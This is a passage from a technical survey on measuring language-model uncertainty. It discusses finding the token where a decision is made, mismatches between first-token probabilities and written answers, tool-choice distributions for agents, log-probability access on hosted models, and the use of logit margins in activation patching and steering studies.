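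The two definitions can give opposite results. If all the models answer "oxygen" to the fire-triangle question, the Bayesian measure is zero, which seems right. It is also zero if they all agree on a false answer, even though the divergence from the truth is then large. Tomov and colleagues construct the reverse case, in which each model is certain of a different answer and all the answers are equally valid. Mutual information is then at its maximum, yet the averaged prediction matches the truth exactly. They count this as a failure of the measure. A Bayesian could reply that the models' disagreement does leave the answer uncertain, and that their average is right by luck.

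Changing the definition doesn't make a single distribution sufficient. In the yes-or-no example, the averaged prediction is 50 percent in both cases, and the difference appears only in the separate models' predictions. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) points out that the Bayesian measure is meaningful only if the assumed prior and likelihood are well specified, which is a strong assumption for a large language model. *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) notes that the measure can also indicate strong disagreement between models whose answers differ only slightly in substance, and proposes a version that takes the distance between answers into account.

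Some researchers doubt that the line between the two kinds of uncertainty is fixed. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) observes that which uncertainty is reducible depends on what one counts as knowledge. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) calls uncertainty epistemic if some available experiment could reduce it. By that definition, the uncertainty in the Pac-Man question is irreducible for a model that must answer at once, but reducible for one that can ask the user which number they want.

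*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) goes further and argues that two categories are too few for all the concepts that researchers have tried to fit into them. It recommends starting from the decision at hand and the consequences of getting it wrong. Always answering "oxygen" is fine when the user needs one component of the fire triangle, but a model asked to simulate a die is useless if it always rolls a four, however confident it is.

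## Finding the tokens that carry the decision

A probability of 0.70 on B predicts how often a model will pick B only if the model states its choice in the next token. Chat models often open with "Sure", restate the question or refuse, so the letter comes several tokens later or never. A researcher who looks up A, B, C and D at the first token will still find four probabilities, and after rescaling they look like any other distribution over answers.

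Five steps guard against this mistake:

1. Generate some replies and find the decision position, where the next token is the choice.
2. List every token that expresses each option at that position, including variants in spacing and capitalisation.
3. Add up the probabilities of each option's tokens.
4. Report the outside probability, which is what the model gives to all the tokens that express none of the options.
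5. Let the model finish its reply, and check whether the text states the option with the largest total.

If $q_k$ is the total for option $k$, the outside probability is $r = 1 - \sum_k q_k$.

### A model that is not about to choose

Suppose a question has two options, A and B, and a researcher reads the distribution at the first token of the reply. "A" has a probability of 0.03, "B" has 0.02, and the other 0.95 is on openings such as "Sure", "The" and "I". Rescaling A and B to sum to 1 gives 0.60 for A and 0.40 for B, with a logit margin of 0.41 and an entropy of 0.67 nats. This looks like a slight preference for A.

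But the model begins with a letter in only about 5 of 100 replies. Its answer in the other 95 depends on text it hasn't written yet. If those replies go on to choose B 90 percent of the time, B's share of all replies is $0.02 + 0.95 \times 0.90 = 0.875$, and the apparent preference for A was an artefact. From the first-token probabilities alone, we can tell only that A's share is between 0.03 and 0.98.

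Another model might give "A" 0.594 and "B" 0.396, with 0.01 left over. Rescaling again produces 0.60 and 0.40, but A's share of the final answers must now lie between 0.594 and 0.604. The two cases look identical if a paper reports only the rescaled figures, so it should also report the outside probability.

The researcher can fix the first case by measuring at a later token. If the model writes "Sure, the answer is", the next token is the choice, and its distribution gives the probability of each option after that opening. The probabilities might be different if the reply began with "The".

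Averaging entropy over the whole reply doesn't remove the need to find the token that carries the decision. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) examined a small Qwen model's answers to graduate-level science questions. The replies averaged 602 tokens, of which one was the answer letter. In a sample of 2,560 replies, mean entropy was 0.2232 nats over all tokens, 0.2237 over all tokens except the answer, and 0.0536 at the answer token. The whole-reply average therefore measured almost entirely how predictable the prose was.

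Many models have separate tokens for "A" and for "A" with a space in front, so a search for only one of them can miss most of the probability. A search can also overstate the probability of answer A, because "A" may instead begin a sentence such as "A common view is that". Plaut and colleagues ruled out such cases by asking for a letter followed by a full stop.

Some options take several tokens. The probability of an option $y$ made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$ is then a product, in which each factor depends on the tokens before it:

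$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

If two options start with the same token, the probability of that token doesn't show which option the model favors. An agent choosing between tools called get_order_details and get_user_details may give "get" a probability near 1 even when it favors neither tool. The decision position is the first token where the names differ.

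### When the first token and the written answer disagree

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often the option with the highest first-token probability differs from the option the model chooses in its written reply. They tested six chat models: three sizes of Llama 2, two versions of Mistral 7B, and the larger Mixtral. They used questions from MMLU, which tests knowledge in 57 subjects, and 414 survey questions about public issues from OpinionQA. They asked each question ten times, with the options in a different order each time. For the main results, the models always chose the most probable token, so random sampling cannot explain the disagreements.

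On OpinionQA the two methods disagreed in 66.2 percent of cases for the smallest Llama 2 model and 13.3 percent for the largest. The figures for MMLU, where the prompt asked for a single letter, were these:

| Model | Mismatch | Accuracy, written answer | Accuracy, first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
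| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

The accuracies differ far less than the mismatch rates suggest. With Mistral 7B v0.1, the two methods disagreed on about one question in seven, yet their scores were within a point of each other. Some disagreements replace one wrong answer with another, and others cancel out across the dataset. This might not matter to someone comparing models on a leaderboard, but anyone who wants to know how confident the model was on one of the disputed questions has the wrong number.

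Refusals caused a large part of the mismatch. Llama 2 7B refused 51.4 percent of the OpinionQA questions, either by picking the survey's "Refused" option or by declining to answer, while the 70B model refused fewer than 10 percent. Llama 2 7B also declined every question on moral scenarios in the knowledge test. First-token scoring still assigns answers to those questions, even though a user would have received none. A considerable share of the mismatch on OpinionQA had other causes.

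Telling the models more explicitly to start with a letter reduced the mismatch on OpinionQA for five of the six, but didn't eliminate it. Showing them a sample reply that ended in "Answer: C" increased the mismatch. For Llama 2 70B, the first-token method then selected C about 85 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent under the strictest instruction, while the written answers were spread more evenly. The sample had shifted the first token toward C more than it had shifted the model's written answers.

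The check against the text can introduce errors. Wang and colleagues found that simple string matching extracted the chosen option correctly from only 55 percent of OpinionQA replies, while a Mistral model they trained on about 1,000 labelled replies was right 99 percent of the time. A poor extractor's mistakes would account for much of the measured mismatch.

*Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by an overlapping team, traced part of the problem to the position of the answer letter. Llama 2 always began with a space token, which made the letter its second token, and Gemma 7B usually wrote "Answer:" first, which made the letter its third. Gemma's first-token choice differed from its written answer on 56.8 percent of MMLU questions. Its accuracy was 50.8 percent by the written answer but 30.2 percent by the first token, not far above the 25 percent expected from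 guessing. Reading the later token instead made the results slightly more stable when the question changed, but still less stable than the written answers.

These are small models from 2023 and early 2024, so their mismatch rates should not be applied to current ones. The evidence on newer models is less direct. *MORABLES* (2025), a test of moral reasoning with fables, reports that the answer labels were consistently among GPT-4o's 20 most probable tokens. This is some evidence that the model follows the answer format, but a label can be in the top 20 without being what the model is about to write.

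*Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) shows that the problem persists in a recent model. On school mathematics problems, the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 4 31B gave its most probable first token a probability of 0.995 and the twentieth-ranked one about 0.0000003, a logit margin of about 15. When the paper forced the model to begin with each of the top 20 tokens in turn, the share of correct answers barely changed, even though such a margin would look like overwhelming confidence. The base model spread its probability more evenly, and its less probable openings did lead to fewer correct answers.

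Post-training can thus give a model a strong habit of beginning its responses in a certain way, which is easy to mistake for a decision. But Kainan and Zychlinski used the first token's probabilities to distinguish refusals from substantive answers with high accuracy, so that token may well carry the decision whether to answer while containing very little information about which answer the model will give.

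Researchers now often design tests so that the decision appears at a known position. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) compares open-weight models from five providers and has them reply with a single letter. For models that reason first, it uses the probability of the final letter, after the reasoning. It then rescales the probabilities over the letters, which leaves out the probability on all other tokens, so that probability still matters.

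### Several wordings of one answer

Letters have few variants, so a researcher can list them all, but this is often impossible when the options are words or phrases. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) give an example of the resulting problem in *Surface Form Competition*. A question asks what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use, and the options are "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". A language model may give most of its probability to "Bathtub" or "A bathtub", which are good answers but aren't on the list. "Whirlpool bath" is a rare phrase and receives little probability, so a worse option made of more common words can receive more.

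This is surface form competition, in which different wordings of one answer split a fixed amount of probability. Holtzman and colleagues give another case, in which GPT-3 is asked for the most populous nation in North America. It ranks "USA" above "Canada", but ranks "Canada" first if the list has "U.S. of A." instead of "USA".

Their remedy compares each option's probability after the question with its probability after a neutral phrase from the same kind of task, such as "the answer is:". They call the result domain conditional pointwise mutual information and choose the option that maximises

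$$\frac{P(y \mid \text{question})}{P(y \mid \text{neutral phrase})}$$

A rare phrase has a small denominator, which compensates for its small numerator. With the largest GPT-3 model, choosing options by this ratio raised accuracy from 33.2 to 58.0 percent on OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, and from 61.0 to 66.7 percent on CommonsenseQA. It lowered accuracy from 57.6 to 53.5 percent on HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the right continuation of a text. Because the ratio can exceed 1, it can't be used as the probability of the selected option.

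Two years later, Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, asked how much damage the competition could do. The ideal correction would add up all the wordings of each answer, but nobody has a complete list of synonyms. They used the outside probability to set a limit instead. Let $p_{(1)}$ and $p_{(2)}$ be the probabilities of the two leading options as worded, and let $r$ be the outside probability. Other wordings can only add to the leader's total, so it is at least $p_{(1)}$. In the worst case all the outside probability belongs to a single rival, whose total is then at most $p_{(2)} + r$. The winner is therefore safe whenever

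$$r < p_{(1)} - p_{(2)}$$

In their example, "Whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "Puddle" has 0.35, which leaves 0.10 for all other answers. Even if all of that went to other words for a puddle, the puddle answers would total 0.45, which is still less than the probability of "Whirlpool bath".

The same arithmetic applies to openings such as "Sure", provided the model sticks to an option once it has written it. If the outside probability is smaller than the gap between the two leading answers, nothing the model writes after the other openings can reverse their order. In the earlier example the gap was 0.01 and the outside probability was 0.95, so the order could still have reversed after the first token.

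Even when we know which answer has the highest total probability, we may not know that probability precisely. In the bath example, the true total for the leading answer could be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.65, and the probability margin anywhere from 0.10 to 0.30. Rescaling gives reasonable values of 0.61 and 0.22, but the ranges are wide enough to matter to a user with a threshold of 0.60.

Wiegreffe and colleagues tested six models on three datasets and found that competition from strings outside the answer options is easy to suppress. When the prompt listed the options and included two worked examples, the probability on those strings could have changed the instruction-tuned models' predictions in at most 5 percent of cases. In this setting, Holtzman and colleagues' correction generally reduced accuracy for the models that benefited from seeing the options.

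More surprisingly, they found that listing the options in the prompt moved probability onto them but made some models less accurate, notably OPT 30B and a smaller GPT-3 model, both trained only to predict text. Low probability outside the options is evidence that the model has identified the form the answer should take, but it doesn't show whether the model's answer is correct. A prompt that improves the format can also change the answer.

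### From tokens to an agent's actions

An agent that can call tools chooses among actions, each of which may take dozens of tokens to write. In *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses*, Xu, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) define a distribution over actions rather than tokens. Their agent handles customer-service requests for a simulated shop. At every turn it can call one of 16 tools or reply to the customer, so it has 17 legal actions.

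Two readings are enough to build the distribution. The next-token probabilities give the chance $c$ that the agent starts a tool call. The probabilities of the tool names, given that it has started one, divide $c$ among the tools, and the reply gets the remainder:

$$\pi_j = c \, P(\text{name}_j \mid \text{call}), \qquad \pi_{\text{reply}} = 1 - c$$

Suppose the agent starts a call with probability 0.9 and, within calls, splits its probability 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 among three tools. The four actions then have probabilities of 0.63, 0.18, 0.09 and 0.10, and an entropy of 1.05 nats. The entropy separates into the uncertainty about whether to call and the uncertainty about what to call:

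$$H(\pi) = H(c, 1-c) + c\,H(\text{names})$$

Here the decision whether to use a tool contributes 0.33 nats and the choice of tool contributes 0.72, so most of the agent's uncertainty is about which tool to use. An engineer who saw only the total might have tried to clarify when the agent should use tools.

Xu and colleagues give several reasons for avoiding the entropy of individual tokens. It is high in free-form reasoning, where many wordings would do, very low in the fixed formatting around a call, and low in arguments that the agent copies from the conversation. These differences don't reflect how sure the agent is about what to do next. Entropy over 17 actions also has a fixed maximum of $\log 17$, or 2.83 nats, whatever the size of the vocabulary.

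Xu and colleagues used the distribution to study what happens when a tool returns something wrong. In 53 tasks, they replaced a genuine order record with an error message and measured Qwen3-8B's next decision. With the genuine records, the median entropy was only about 0.005 nats, but in 22 tasks it was above 0.01, high enough for a fall to be visible. The error message pushed entropy below that level in 15 of the 22 and changed the most probable action in 15. In at least eight tasks, then, the agent must have become more certain as it switched to a different action. They therefore record which action is most probable as well as how concentrated the distribution is.

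They also add up the probabilities of related actions, which is like pooling token variants but on a larger scale. Two of the tools re-read information that may have changed, and seven alter the shop's records. After some false but plausible tool results, probability moved from the tools that re-read information to the tools that alter records. That shift may matter more for safety than which particular tool the agent is most likely to call.

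The construction has two weak points. Everything other than a tool call counts as a reply, so an agent that tends to write a sentence before calling a tool will appear to favour replying. No probability is left over to reveal this problem, so the researcher has to read the agent's full turns to find it. The distribution also covers only the tool's name, not its arguments, so cancelling the right order and cancelling the wrong one count as the same action.

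### Which models reveal their probabilities

All of this assumes that the researcher can see the distribution. Researchers who run a model with public weights on their own hardware can see every probability, as Xu and colleagues did. Hosted models return much less. OpenAI's *Changelog* and its developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, describe the restrictions on the company's recent models. For some earlier models, the best evidence is a set of user tests in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum.

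| Model | Log-probabilities available | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | None | OpenAI |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning switched off | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | The chosen token; requests for two or more alternatives often failed | *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* |
| GPT-4o | The 20 most probable tokens | *MORABLES* |
| Claude 3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek R1 | None, as of 2025 | *MORABLES* |
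| Qwen2.5-7B, hosted by Together AI | The 5 most probable tokens | Bahuguna |
| Qwen3-8B, run locally | Every token | Xu and colleagues |

These methods therefore can't be used on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable model in the table, or on GPT-6.1 Sol. They can be used on GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna only with reasoning switched off, so the distribution describes a decision made without reasoning. The same model might decide differently after reasoning, so values computed from this distribution shouldn't be attached to an answer it reached that way.

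Access to log-probabilities can also depend on the interface and the output settings. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, a thread on Google's developer forum, Jiri_Podivin reported an error when requesting them from Gemini 2.0 Flash through an interface that imitates OpenAI's. Kainan and Zychlinski did obtain the top 20 tokens from the same model. In another forum report, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user who wanted confidence scores for classification labels got an empty list of log-probabilities whenever the request enforced a fixed data format. A fixed format would otherwise be a convenient way to make the label appear at a known position.

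Without log-probabilities, a researcher can run the same prompt many times and count the answers. The counts come from the written replies, so no first-token mismatch can arise. But they are coarse, because an option that never appears in 100 runs could still have a probability of about 3 percent ($0.97^{100} \approx 0.05$).

### Working from an incomplete list

A list of the top $k$ tokens is often enough. If the options are four letters and all their tokens are on the list, it gives their totals, their margin and the outside probability exactly. It doesn't give the exact entropy over the full vocabulary, which also depends on the tokens the interface left out.

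Rescaling the listed probabilities to add up to one, as Bouchard and colleagues do, gives an entropy that is never higher than the true one. Rescaling moves probability from the least likely tokens to the most likely ones, which makes the distribution more concentrated. The size of the error depends on how much probability is missing and how thinly the model spreads it.

Let $r$ be the unseen probability and $M$ the number of tokens that share it. Their contribution to entropy is smallest if one token has all of it and largest if all $M$ have equal parts:

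$$r \log\frac{1}{r} \ \le\ \text{unseen contribution} \ \le\ r\log\frac{M}{r}$$

If 100,000 unseen tokens share a probability of 0.05, they contribute between about 0.15 and 0.73 nats to the entropy. The upper end is larger than the entropy of a fair coin flip, 0.69 nats.

The listed probabilities narrow the range. No unseen token can be more probable than the last one listed, $p_{(k)}$, so each has a surprisal of at least $-\log p_{(k)}$, and together they contribute at least $-r \log p_{(k)}$ to the entropy. Suppose an interface returns five tokens with probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01. They add up to 0.95 and contribute 0.97 nats. The unseen tokens share the remaining 0.05, and none can exceed 0.01, so they contribute at least $0.05 \times 4.61 = 0.23$ nats. The true entropy is therefore between 1.20 and 1.70 nats. Rescaling the five listed probabilities to sum to 1 gives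 an entropy of 0.97 nats, which is below the entire range.

The error also varies from prompt to prompt. When the model is nearly certain, the listed tokens hold almost all the probability, and the rescaled entropy is close to correct. When the distribution is flat, the list omits more of it, and the rescaled entropy cannot exceed $\log k$, or 1.61 nats for five tokens. Truncation therefore shrinks the differences among the most uncertain cases, which are usually the ones a researcher wants to detect.

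If the interface returns only the chosen token's probability, we can still bound the margin and entropy at temperature zero, where the chosen token is the most probable one. If its probability is 0.90, the second most probable token has at most 0.10, so the margin is between 0.80 and 0.90. With 100,000 other tokens in the vocabulary, entropy ranges from 0.33 nats if one of them has all the remaining probability to 1.48 nats if they share it equally. At higher temperatures the chosen token may not be the most probable one, and then even the top probability is unknown.

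A token missing from the list can be at most as probable as the last token listed. Suppose "A" has probability 0.98, the last of five listed tokens has 0.0004, and "B" isn't listed. Then "B" has probability at most 0.0004, so the logit margin is at least $\log(0.98/0.0004) = 7.8$. If three missing tokens could express B, each might have up to 0.0004, and the lower bound on the pooled margin drops to 6.7.

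Bahuguna applied this rule to 12,672 replies with five listed tokens per position. In 12,344 of them, at least two option letters were on the list, which fixes the margin exactly because an absent letter cannot outrank a listed one. In 261 replies only one letter was listed, and he recorded the margin as a lower bound. The remaining 67 had no usable margin, mostly because they contained no answer. He did not assign a missing letter its maximum possible value and treat the result as a measurement. Doing so would understate the margin when the model is most certain, since that is when the other letters fall off the list.

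## Choosing between top probability, margin and entropy

Once a researcher has the distribution at the decision position, the best summary of it depends on the question:

| Question | Measure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How close is the contest between two options? | Margin | It depends on those two options alone |
| How likely is the chosen answer to be right? | Top-one probability, once calibrated | It equals the expected accuracy |
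| How many options are still in play? | Entropy | It takes every option into account |

If the whole distribution is calibrated, an answer with a probability of 0.50 is right half the time, whether the runner-up has 0.48 or 0.17. The runner-up's probability matters when we want to know how easily the choice could change. The runner-up overtakes the top answer only if their logits shift relative to each other by more than the logit margin.

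Entropy is useful when there are many options. Suppose the leading option has a probability of 0.50. If a single rival has the other 0.50, the entropy is 0.69 nats, the same as for two equally likely options. If 99 rivals share it equally, the entropy is 2.99 nats, about the same as for 20 equally likely options. Someone who has to check the alternatives by hand has much more work in the second case. The top probability is the same in both cases, and the margin is larger in the second (0.495 against 0).

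For spotting wrong answers, the choice between probability and entropy often makes little difference, as the results of Hendrycks and Gimpel and of Goloburda and colleagues showed. The choice can then depend on which is easier to compute. Kang, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning*, train models to use tools by returning to failed attempts and retrying the tool calls whose tokens had the lowest average probability. Their sampling software returns the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote without extra computation, whereas entropy requires probabilities for the full vocabulary. Ranking the calls at random instead lowered average accuracy from 53.9 to 51.0 percent.

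To justify the substitution, they report a correlation of 0.84 between this probability and entropy at failed tool calls. But each data point is an average over one training step, so the two measures might still rank individual tool calls differently even though they move together over the course of training.

### Why researchers who trace decisions use logit margins

The choice of measure matters more when the aim is to find which parts of a network produced a decision. A common method is activation patching. In an example from Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, it works like this:

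1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save its internal activations.
2. Run it on an altered prompt, "The Colosseum is in", where the right answer is Rome.
3. Run the altered prompt again, but replace the output of one component with its saved output from the first run.
4. Measure how far the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris".

Repeating the last two steps for every component produces a map of the components that matter. To compare them, the researcher needs a scale on which their effects add up, and the logit margin comes close to providing one. The final residual stream is a sum of what the components wrote to it. Let $r_i$ be the contribution of component $i$, $s$ the number by which the final normalisation divides the stream, and $w_a$ and $w_b$ the rows of the unembedding matrix for two tokens. Apart from a constant,

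$$z_a - z_b = \frac{1}{s}\sum_i (w_a - w_b)\cdot r_i$$

As long as $s$ stays the same, each component adds its own term to the margin, regardless of the others. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with an unfinished sentence in which John and Mary go to a store and John gives some milk to someone. The model has to name the recipient, Mary. John's name appears twice and Mary's once, so a component that lowered the logit of any repeated name by 1 would always add 1 to the margin of "Mary" over "John". Its effect on the probability of "Mary" would depend on what the other components add to the logits. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

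Probabilities also saturate as they approach 100 percent. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) calculate in *Forbidden Facts* that raising a token's probability from 99 to 99.9999 percent requires increasing its logit by 9.22, with the other logits held constant. The probability rises by less than one percentage point and the log-probability by only 0.01, so a component that produced this change would look unimportant by either measure.

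The layer at which a decision appears to take place can depend on the measure. Heimersheim and Nanda plot several measures by layer for a patching experiment on the Eiffel Tower prompt in GPT-2 Medium. The rank of the right answer jumps at about layer 15. Its probability jumps at about layer 17, where the logit margin rises only modestly, and then levels off.

The margin is only approximately additive, because $s$ depends on the whole residual stream and later components respond to earlier ones. Heimersheim and Nanda describe "backup" components that take over when a researcher disables the usual one. In one study they cite, the backups compensated for about 70 percent of the lost effect, so the disabled component appeared less than a third as important as it was.

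*Forbidden Facts* directly tests additivity using a closely related measure, the log-odds of the right answer. Wang and colleagues told Llama 2 chat models to complete factual statements truthfully but without using a certain word. When the forbidden word was the right answer, the 7-billion-parameter model's odds of giving it fell more than a thousandfold on average. The researchers split the model's final residual stream into 1,057 components and found that the 35 most important together could account for the whole effect. The sum of the components' separate effects was smaller than their combined effect, although the two were close when only a few components were involved.

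### One experiment, two measures

Zhang and Nanda tested how much the choice of measure matters. Meng and colleagues had proposed in 2022 that GPT-2 XL retrieves a fact mainly while processing the last token of the fact's subject. Zhang and Nanda patched the feed-forward outputs at every token, five neighbouring layers at a time, using 145 pairs of factual prompts. They divided the total effect at the last subject token by the total effect at the middle subject tokens.

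| How they altered the prompt | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit margin |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced the subject with a similar one | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Added random noise to the subject | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The last token has by far the largest effect when effects are measured by probability, but its lead is small when they are measured by logit margin. If the prompt is altered with random noise, the middle tokens have the larger total effect on the logit margin. Nobody knows independently how much each token matters here, so the experiment doesn't establish which measure is right. It does show that support for Meng and colleagues' proposal depends heavily on the measure, and also on how the experimenter alters the prompt.

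A second experiment had a better-established answer to compare against. Earlier researchers had mapped how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like the one about John and Mary, and had found two attention heads (units within a layer's attention part) that lower the logit of the right name. With an altered prompt, the right name's average probability was already down to 0.03, so patching in one of these heads could reduce it by 0.03 at most. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean, which put the threshold at −0.027. One of the two heads scored −0.022, so it was not detected.

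When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the correct name's probability fell to 0.0005, and probability detected neither head. The logit margin detected both because it has no lower bound. They therefore advise against using probability to search for important components.

### What a logit margin leaves out

A margin cancels out anything that affects both options equally. This is useful if a component raises the logits of all names, because such a component doesn't help the model choose between Mary and John. The drawback is that the margin ignores every third option. Suppose an intervention changes the probabilities like this:

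| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mary | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| John | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| All other tokens | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Logit margin, Mary over John | 1.39 | 2.08 |
| Log-odds of Mary | −0.41 | −2.44 |

The margin has risen, although the model is now much less likely to write either name.

Patching makes this problem worse, because an intervention that only damages the network can look like a success. Suppose that on the Colosseum prompt the model gives "Rome" a probability of 0.90 and "Paris" 0.001, a margin of −6.8 for Paris over Rome. If a patch damaged the network so much that all 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary became equally likely, the margin would rise by 6.8 logits to 0, even though the probability of "Paris" would fall to 0.00002. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking the two options separately. They also recommend computing several measures, though they trust the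 logit margin most when the measures disagree.

The log-odds in the last row of the table are a partial remedy. They compare one option with all the others combined:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Wang and colleagues prove in *Forbidden Facts* that adding $c$ to a token's logit, with the others held constant, raises its log-odds by exactly $c$. The log-odds therefore don't saturate, and they fall when a third option's logit rises. However, they also respond to components that raise or lower the logits of all names together. For a contest between two options, reporting the logit margin alongside the outside probability is simpler.

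### Pain, pleasure and points

Two studies from 2026 use logit margins to study choices that matter outside the laboratory. In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (Bianco and Shiller, 2026), Gemma-2-9B-it plays a game in which it picks 1, 2 or 3 and earns that many points. In some versions picking 3 also brings "pain", and in others picking 2 brings "pleasure", with the intensity given as a number or in words.

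In preliminary trials, the model always picked 3 when the prompt mentioned neither pain nor pleasure. When the prompt rated pain on a numerical scale, the model never picked 3 and almost always picked 2. Pleasure had a similar effect when the prompt gave its intensity as a number (486 of 497 valid replies were 2), but almost no effect when the prompt described it in words (1 of 400).

Bianco and Shiller defined the margin as the logit of "2" minus the logit of "3", pooling the token variants of each digit. This ignores option 1, which the model picked in only 17 of 1,844 valid replies. They then took the difference between the model's average activations on pleasure and pain prompts and added it to the activations at a chosen point in the network, a technique called steering. The average margin without any intervention was 1.25. These are the changes from that baseline, with steering at a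 strength of 200 in either direction:

| Intervention | Change in margin |
|---|---|
| Steer towards pleasure, residual stream after layer 15 | +0.94 |
| Steer towards pain, same place | −1.56 |
| Steer in either direction, attention output of layer 14 | +2.00 and −2.19 |
| Remove the pleasure–pain direction, residual stream after layer 15 | −0.13 |
| Replace the activation there with the pain or pleasure average | 0.00 |
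| Control: steer along the direction that separates "2" from "3" in the unembedding matrix | +49.8 and −59.2 |

Steering towards pain at layer 15 lowered the margin to −0.31. If "2" and "3" were the only options, the probability of "2" would have fallen from 0.78 to 0.42, so the average preference reversed. But this required a very strong intervention. Small ones had almost no effect, and at layer 13 steering had the opposite effect. The control shows the method could move the margin a long way. The weak effect of removing the direction suggests that the decision doesn't depend much on it at that point, perhaps because other parts of the network carry the same information. The study covers only the first 16 of the model's 42 layers, so the layers it calls "late" are in the first half of the network.

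The choice of measure can also change the results substantially. At layer 15, steering strength had a correlation of 0.94 with the probability of "2" normalized over "2" and "3" alone, but only 0.20 with its probability over the full vocabulary. For steering a single attention head in layer 14, the correlations were 0.88 and −0.23. Stronger steering of that head tended to raise the probability of "2" relative to "3" but, if anything, made the model less likely to write "2".

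Bianco and Shiller conclude that the two-option measure captures the decision better. That is reasonable for the choice between 2 and 3, but the negative correlation also means that probability was moving to other tokens, which the margin doesn't measure. The correlations come from 38 readings at 19 steering strengths, so their exact values deserve little weight.

### Rules and consequences

Shi asked models whether an action was acceptable, judged either by a rule or by its effects on the people involved. The margin was the log ratio of the pooled probabilities of the "acceptable" and "unacceptable" tokens. Shi trained a simple classifier on the model's activations to tell rule questions from outcome questions, and steered the model along the direction the classifier had learned.

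In Qwen2.5-7B, steering at layer 10 raised the margin by an average of 2.24 on questions where "acceptable" was the right answer. At a lower strength, the average size of the shift was 1.72, compared with 0.78 and 0.64 for two random directions of the same length. The random directions thus produced roughly 40 percent of the effect, which is why such controls are necessary.

These large shifts changed few answers, and overall accuracy rose from 61.3 to 65.0 percent. A shift of 2 logits towards "acceptable" can reverse an answer only if its margin was between −2 and 0. If the margin was −7, it becomes −5, and the probability of "acceptable" rises from 0.0009 to 0.007. The answer stays the same, and the change in probability is so small that a researcher could easily miss it.

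Shi also wrote ten pairs of questions for which the rule and the outcomes called for opposite answers. Steering corrected three of the ten answers to rule questions but changed none of the ten answers to outcome questions, even though it raised their margins by 2.61 on average. Shi argues that this rules out a general push towards "acceptable", which should have reversed answers in both groups.

The argument is weak because a general push cannot reverse answers that are already "acceptable" or that favor the other answer by a wide margin. The two groups may have started with different margins. Publishing each question's margin before and after steering would help settle this, though ten questions per group is very few.

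Removing the direction had almost no effect, as in the study of pain and pleasure. Shi therefore claims only that the direction is sufficient to shift the model's judgments, not that it is necessary. An influence can shift the logit margin without ever changing a decision, so any report of a shift should also give the share of decisions that changed.

### Neurons that raise entropy without changing the answer

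Entropy has a complication of its own. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied neurons in the last layer that change the model's overall confidence while having little effect on which token it ranks first. A neuron here is a unit in the feed-forward part of a layer, and when active it adds a fixed vector to the residual stream. These "entropy neurons" work in four steps:

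1. The neuron adds a large vector in a direction that the unembedding matrix almost ignores, so it has little direct effect on any logit.
2. The vector makes the residual stream larger, so the final normalisation divides by a larger number.
3. That division shrinks the rest of the stream, including the part that determines the logits. All the logits shrink by the same factor.
4. Softmax turns the smaller logits into a flatter distribution, with the tokens in the same order.

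If the normalisation divides by $s'$ instead of $s$, then, leaving aside any constant term in the normalisation, the new logits are

$$z'_i = \frac{s}{s'}\,z_i$$

This has the same effect as raising the temperature to $s'/s$. Suppose two options have a logit margin of 4, and an entropy neuron multiplies $s$ by 1.5. The leading option's probability falls from 0.98 to 0.94, entropy rises from 0.09 to 0.24 nats, and the margin shrinks to 2.67. Entropy neurons can therefore change all three measures, and only the order of the options stays the same.

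Stolfo and colleagues tested the mechanism in GPT-2 Small by fixing each neuron's activation at its average and measuring how much the model's predictions changed over 25,600 tokens. They did this once letting the normalisation scale vary and once holding it constant. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two results hardly differed. For six entropy neurons, holding the scale constant removed much of the effect, and in some cases nearly all of it. In Llama 2 7B, fixing entropy neurons changed the entropy but rarely changed which token was most probable.

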